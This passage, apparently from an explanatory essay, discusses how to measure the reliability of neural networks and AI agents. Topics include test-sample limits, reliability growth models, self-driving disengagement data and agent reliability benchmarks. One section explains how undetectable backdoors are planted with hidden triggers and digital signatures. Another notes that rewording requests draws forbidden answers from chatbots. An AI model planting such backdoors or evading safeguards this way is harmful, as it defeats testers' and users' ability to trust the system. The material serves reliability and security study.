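After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion. A tester who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable will get a more favourable estimate, but the confidence comes mostly from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with earlier products, but judged that it could not make up for so large a shortfall in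 testing.

The problem remains even though neural networks run fast. A chip that classifies 10,000 images per second could process three billion in three and a half days, but the tester would still need three billion independent images and a correct label for each. At ten seconds per image, one person would need about 950 years of nonstop work to label them. If that person mislabelled one image in a thousand, a perfect network would appear to fail three million times.

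### Estimating a failure rate with few labels

Most networks fail often enough for testers to measure the failure rate directly, but testers still need labels, which are expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that is considering a network trained abroad to judge whether scans show a malignant growth. The hospital can collect plenty of scans from its own patients, but labeling a scan reliably may require a biopsy.

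The basic method is to label a random sample and count the mistakes. A tester can improve on it by dividing the inputs into groups whose accuracy differs. Suppose the network is confident about 80% of scans and right on 99% of those, and unsure about the other 20% and right on 60% of those. Its overall accuracy is 91.2%. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result, which determines how many labels the tester needs, is

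random sample: 0.912 × 0.088 = 0.080

sample split 80:20 between the groups: 0.8 × (0.99 × 0.01) + 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.056

The divided sample therefore needs about 30% fewer labels for the same precision. But it works well only if the network's confidence predicts its accuracy well, and Li and colleagues found that the advantage drops sharply when the network fits the hospital's data badly, which is when the hospital most needs the test. They instead looked at the outputs of the network's last hidden layer (the one before the output layer) and chose a small set of inputs whose outputs were distributed like those of the whole unlabelled collection. This needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

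Li and colleagues present their method as a generalisation of code coverage. In their view, coverage makes testing efficient because it avoids repeating similar tests and includes different kinds of input. This justifies using a network's internal activity to choose a representative sample, a more modest aim than finding faults.

### Why the evidence expires

The 3/n limit holds only if the tests come from the operational profile, and the inputs to a network often change. Suppose sunlit castles make up one in 10,000 photographs when the tester draws 3,000. The network that judges by the sky has a 74% chance of being tested on none of them, so it may well pass every test, and the tester will then report a failure probability below 0.1%. If a new app later sends the network mostly holiday photographs, and sunlit castles become one in ten, the network will fail on at least 10% of its inputs.

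The tests also have to be independent. A car's camera can record 3,000 frames in a couple of minutes, but consecutive frames are almost identical. If 3,000 frames come from 30 short drives, and the network tends to be right or wrong for a whole drive, the frames count as closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Some users deliberately look for failures. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer to one in 1,000 rewordings of a request, someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of getting one. Attackers who compute adversarial examples can find failures far more effectively than by random rewording, and once someone has found a failure, others can repeat it. With such users, the operational profile depends on the network's weaknesses, so the tester cannot sample from it in advance.

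Finally, the estimate applies only to the version of the network that was tested, so 3,000 tests without a failure on one version set no upper limit on the failure rate of a retrained one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies this to the whole system around a model. A change to a prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier results, so engineers have to record the change and retest the parts it affects. A developer who updates a model every month has at most a month of operating evidence about the current version.

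### Reliability growth models

Engineers often test a program, repair it after each failure, and continue testing. Failures usually become rarer, and a reliability growth model uses the pattern to predict how often the program will fail in future. In a model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate φ. After i repairs,

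failure rate = φ × (N − i)

With ten faults and φ = 0.01 per hour, the program fails about once every 10 hours at first, once every 20 hours after five repairs, and once every 100 hours after nine.

The formula assumes that every repair removes one fault and adds none. If half of the repairs also added a new fault, about 7.5 faults would remain after five repairs, and the program would fail every 13 hours instead of every 20. If every repair added a new fault, the failure rate would never fall. Some later models allow for imperfect repairs, but engineers then have to estimate how often a repair goes wrong.

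The assumption is reasonable for a corrected line of code, but less so for retraining, which can introduce new mistakes anywhere in the network. There is also no fixed number N that falls by one at each step. Engineers can still measure whether successive versions fail less often, but they cannot assume that the improvement will continue.

Pan, Hong and Xie do this with reports from self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They count disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and model the expected number in month t as

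expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, so ranking the companies by raw counts would give the wrong order. The monthly figures also varied more than the model predicts for independent events, and Waymo's variance was about twice the predicted value. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this extra variation, Waymo's decline could have been due to chance, while the declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear. They recommend treating Waymo's result as a reason to keep monitoring rather than as progress.

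A disengagement is not necessarily a failure, and a car can drive dangerously without one. The rate can also fall because a company moves to easier roads or because its safety drivers intervene less readily. The data therefore show that two companies' disengagement rates fell, but not that any particular software change made their cars safer.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a network so that it appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a dishonest supplier could train a face-recognition system to admit anyone who wears glasses with a certain pattern, but to work normally on every other face.

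Random tests miss a backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger. Suppose the trigger is one particular setting of 64 bits in an image, and the tests set those bits at random. Each test then has a 1 in 2^64 chance of containing the trigger. Even with three billion tests, the chance that at least one contains it is less than one in five billion.

The 3/n limit is still correct here, because the network does fail extremely rarely on ordinary inputs. But the limit does not apply to inputs chosen by someone who knows the trigger, who can make the network fail every time. A low failure rate on the operational profile is therefore no evidence that a network has no backdoor.

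*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that finding a backdoor by testing can be impossible in practice, however cleverly the inputs are chosen. The method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a check to the network for a valid signature hidden in the input. If the input contains one, the network gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only run the original and altered networks cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

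This result holds for any classifier, but it assumes that secure digital signatures exist, that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time, and that the tester cannot read the weights. Someone who could read them might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

A second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple kinds of network, which have a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution and otherwise trains honestly. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard. The theorem rules out a general test that would find every backdoor in every network. Real backdoors may still be detectable, since most attackers use cruder methods, and nobody has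 proved the same result for large language models. Buyers who cannot trust a supplier can avoid this attack by training the network themselves, if they can trust their data and software.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

The classical definition is especially hard to apply to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent may encounter almost any web page or request, so nobody can write down its operational profile. It is also unclear whether an agent has failed when it reaches the right result by an unsafe route. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure four dimensions of behaviour that also matter in safety-critical industries, each on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of estimating a failure probability.

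The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. Others had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so this team used only the other 26. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the combined scores.

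| Dimension | What the team measured | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | 0.69–0.84 |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.43–0.84 |
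| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how seriously | 0.77–1.00 |

The overall score, the average of the first three rows, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

Part of the consistency score concerns outcomes alone. If an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs, the score for that task is

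outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task solved 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. Even at that success rate, the probability of eight successes in a row is only 0.9^8, or 0.43, if the runs are independent, so an agent that does the same job eight times a day would fail at least once on most days.

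The score also distinguishes between agents with equal accuracy. One agent might always solve the same 80 of 100 tasks and never the other 20, which gives a consistency of 1. Another might solve each task 80% of the time, which gives a consistency of 0.36. The first is easier to use safely because its operator can learn which tasks not to give it. But high consistency doesn't imply high accuracy. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

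Five runs per task also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs and scoring a perfect 1. Its average score is 0.71 instead of 0.64. Correcting for this would lower the published range for outcome consistency from 0.55–0.87 to about 0.44–0.84. The team chose to describe the runs it observed, so the published scores are correct for those runs but slightly too high as predictions of future runs. An earlier formula made agents look less consistent than they are, because it gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results. The team corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake.

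Most agents handled failing tools well, but rewording the instructions often reduced their accuracy. Their confidence only weakly indicated which tasks they had solved. Given a randomly chosen solved task and a randomly chosen failed one, an agent was more confident about the solved one 54% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

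### Objections to the agent study

The main claim in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. That comparison depends heavily on how the paper defines its reliability score. Many agents were already close to the maximum for robustness, so that part of the score had little room to rise. The predictability score also depends on accuracy, since an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The separate measures are therefore more informative than the overall score.

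A review on PREreview, a site for open peer review, criticizes an earlier version of the paper for weighting the three dimensions equally when their importance depends on the use. It also questions relying on agents' stated confidence, using a language model to judge harm, and testing on two general-purpose benchmarks that leave out fields like medicine and law. The paper acknowledges most of these limits and lets users choose their own weights.

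The number of tasks is also small. Suppose an agent committed no serious violations in five runs of all 26 τ-bench tasks. Treating the 130 runs as independent would give an upper limit of 2.3% on its rate of serious violations. If repeated runs of a task tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 11%. Both limits are far above the failure rates that aviation requires.

Another objection is that agents will become reliable anyway as their accuracy improves. According to the paper, this holds for an agent that is always right, but current agents are far from that. In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes unattended work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. They also concede that if their reliability scores kept rising at a constant rate, agents would reach 100% in about three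 years. They do not expect this, because they think cutting failures from 10% to 1% is about as hard as cutting them from 1% to 0.1%.

### Applying reliability engineering to AI

Pan, Hong and Xie stay closer to the classical definition. They argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence collected under those conditions. They think engineers can use the established methods for AI but should reinterpret several of the terms.

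| Term | Usual meaning | Meaning for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Required function | Correct output | Also sound reasoning, permitted actions and proper use of tools |
| Operating time | Hours or cycles | Miles driven, hours spent on tasks, or number of tool calls |
| Stress in accelerated tests | Heat, vibration or heavy use | Reworded questions, unbalanced training data or misleading web pages |
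| Repair | Replacing a part or correcting code | Retraining, changing a policy or restricting permissions |
| Valid evidence | Tests of the same design | Tests of the same model, documents and tools |

Under the broader definition of function, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, and a system succeeds if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the question to a person. This makes sense for an agent that acts on its reasoning, but it requires an oracle for every step. Pan and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. Their rule needs a limit on how often a system may decline, because otherwise a system that passed every question to a person would never fail.

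Accelerated testing is harder to apply to neural networks than the table suggests. Engineers who test a part at high temperature can often use a physical law to calculate how long it would last at normal temperature. No comparable law connects a chatbot's failure rate on deliberately misleading pages with its failure rate on ordinary ones. Tests on misleading pages can help find weaknesses and check safeguards, but they do not give a failure rate for normal use.

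The paper's examples also come from self-driving cars and image classifiers, although agents motivate much of its framework. It acknowledges that most of the agent studies it cites are preprints that use simulated tasks or artificial faults, and that nobody has yet measured how much its recommended controls reduce failures in real use.

The two papers disagree mainly about what to do first. Rabanser and colleagues want to measure behaviour now and settle the formal definitions later, while Pan and colleagues want engineers to state the function and conditions before making any claim. The first approach is more practical for comparing general-purpose models, because no single set of conditions applies to all their users. But an overall score of 0.87 is not a probability, so an airline that wants to know how many refunds its agent will get wrong next month needs the second approach.

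To estimate how often the agent gets refunds wrong, the airline has to record how many refunds the agent handles as well as how many go wrong. Ten wrong refunds are a failure rate of 1% if the agent handled 1,000 and 0.001% if it handled a million. Public collections of AI incidents usually don't include how much each system was used. Pan and colleagues therefore use them to identify types of failure but not to estimate rates. They call for shared records that link each failure to the system's version and the amount of use.
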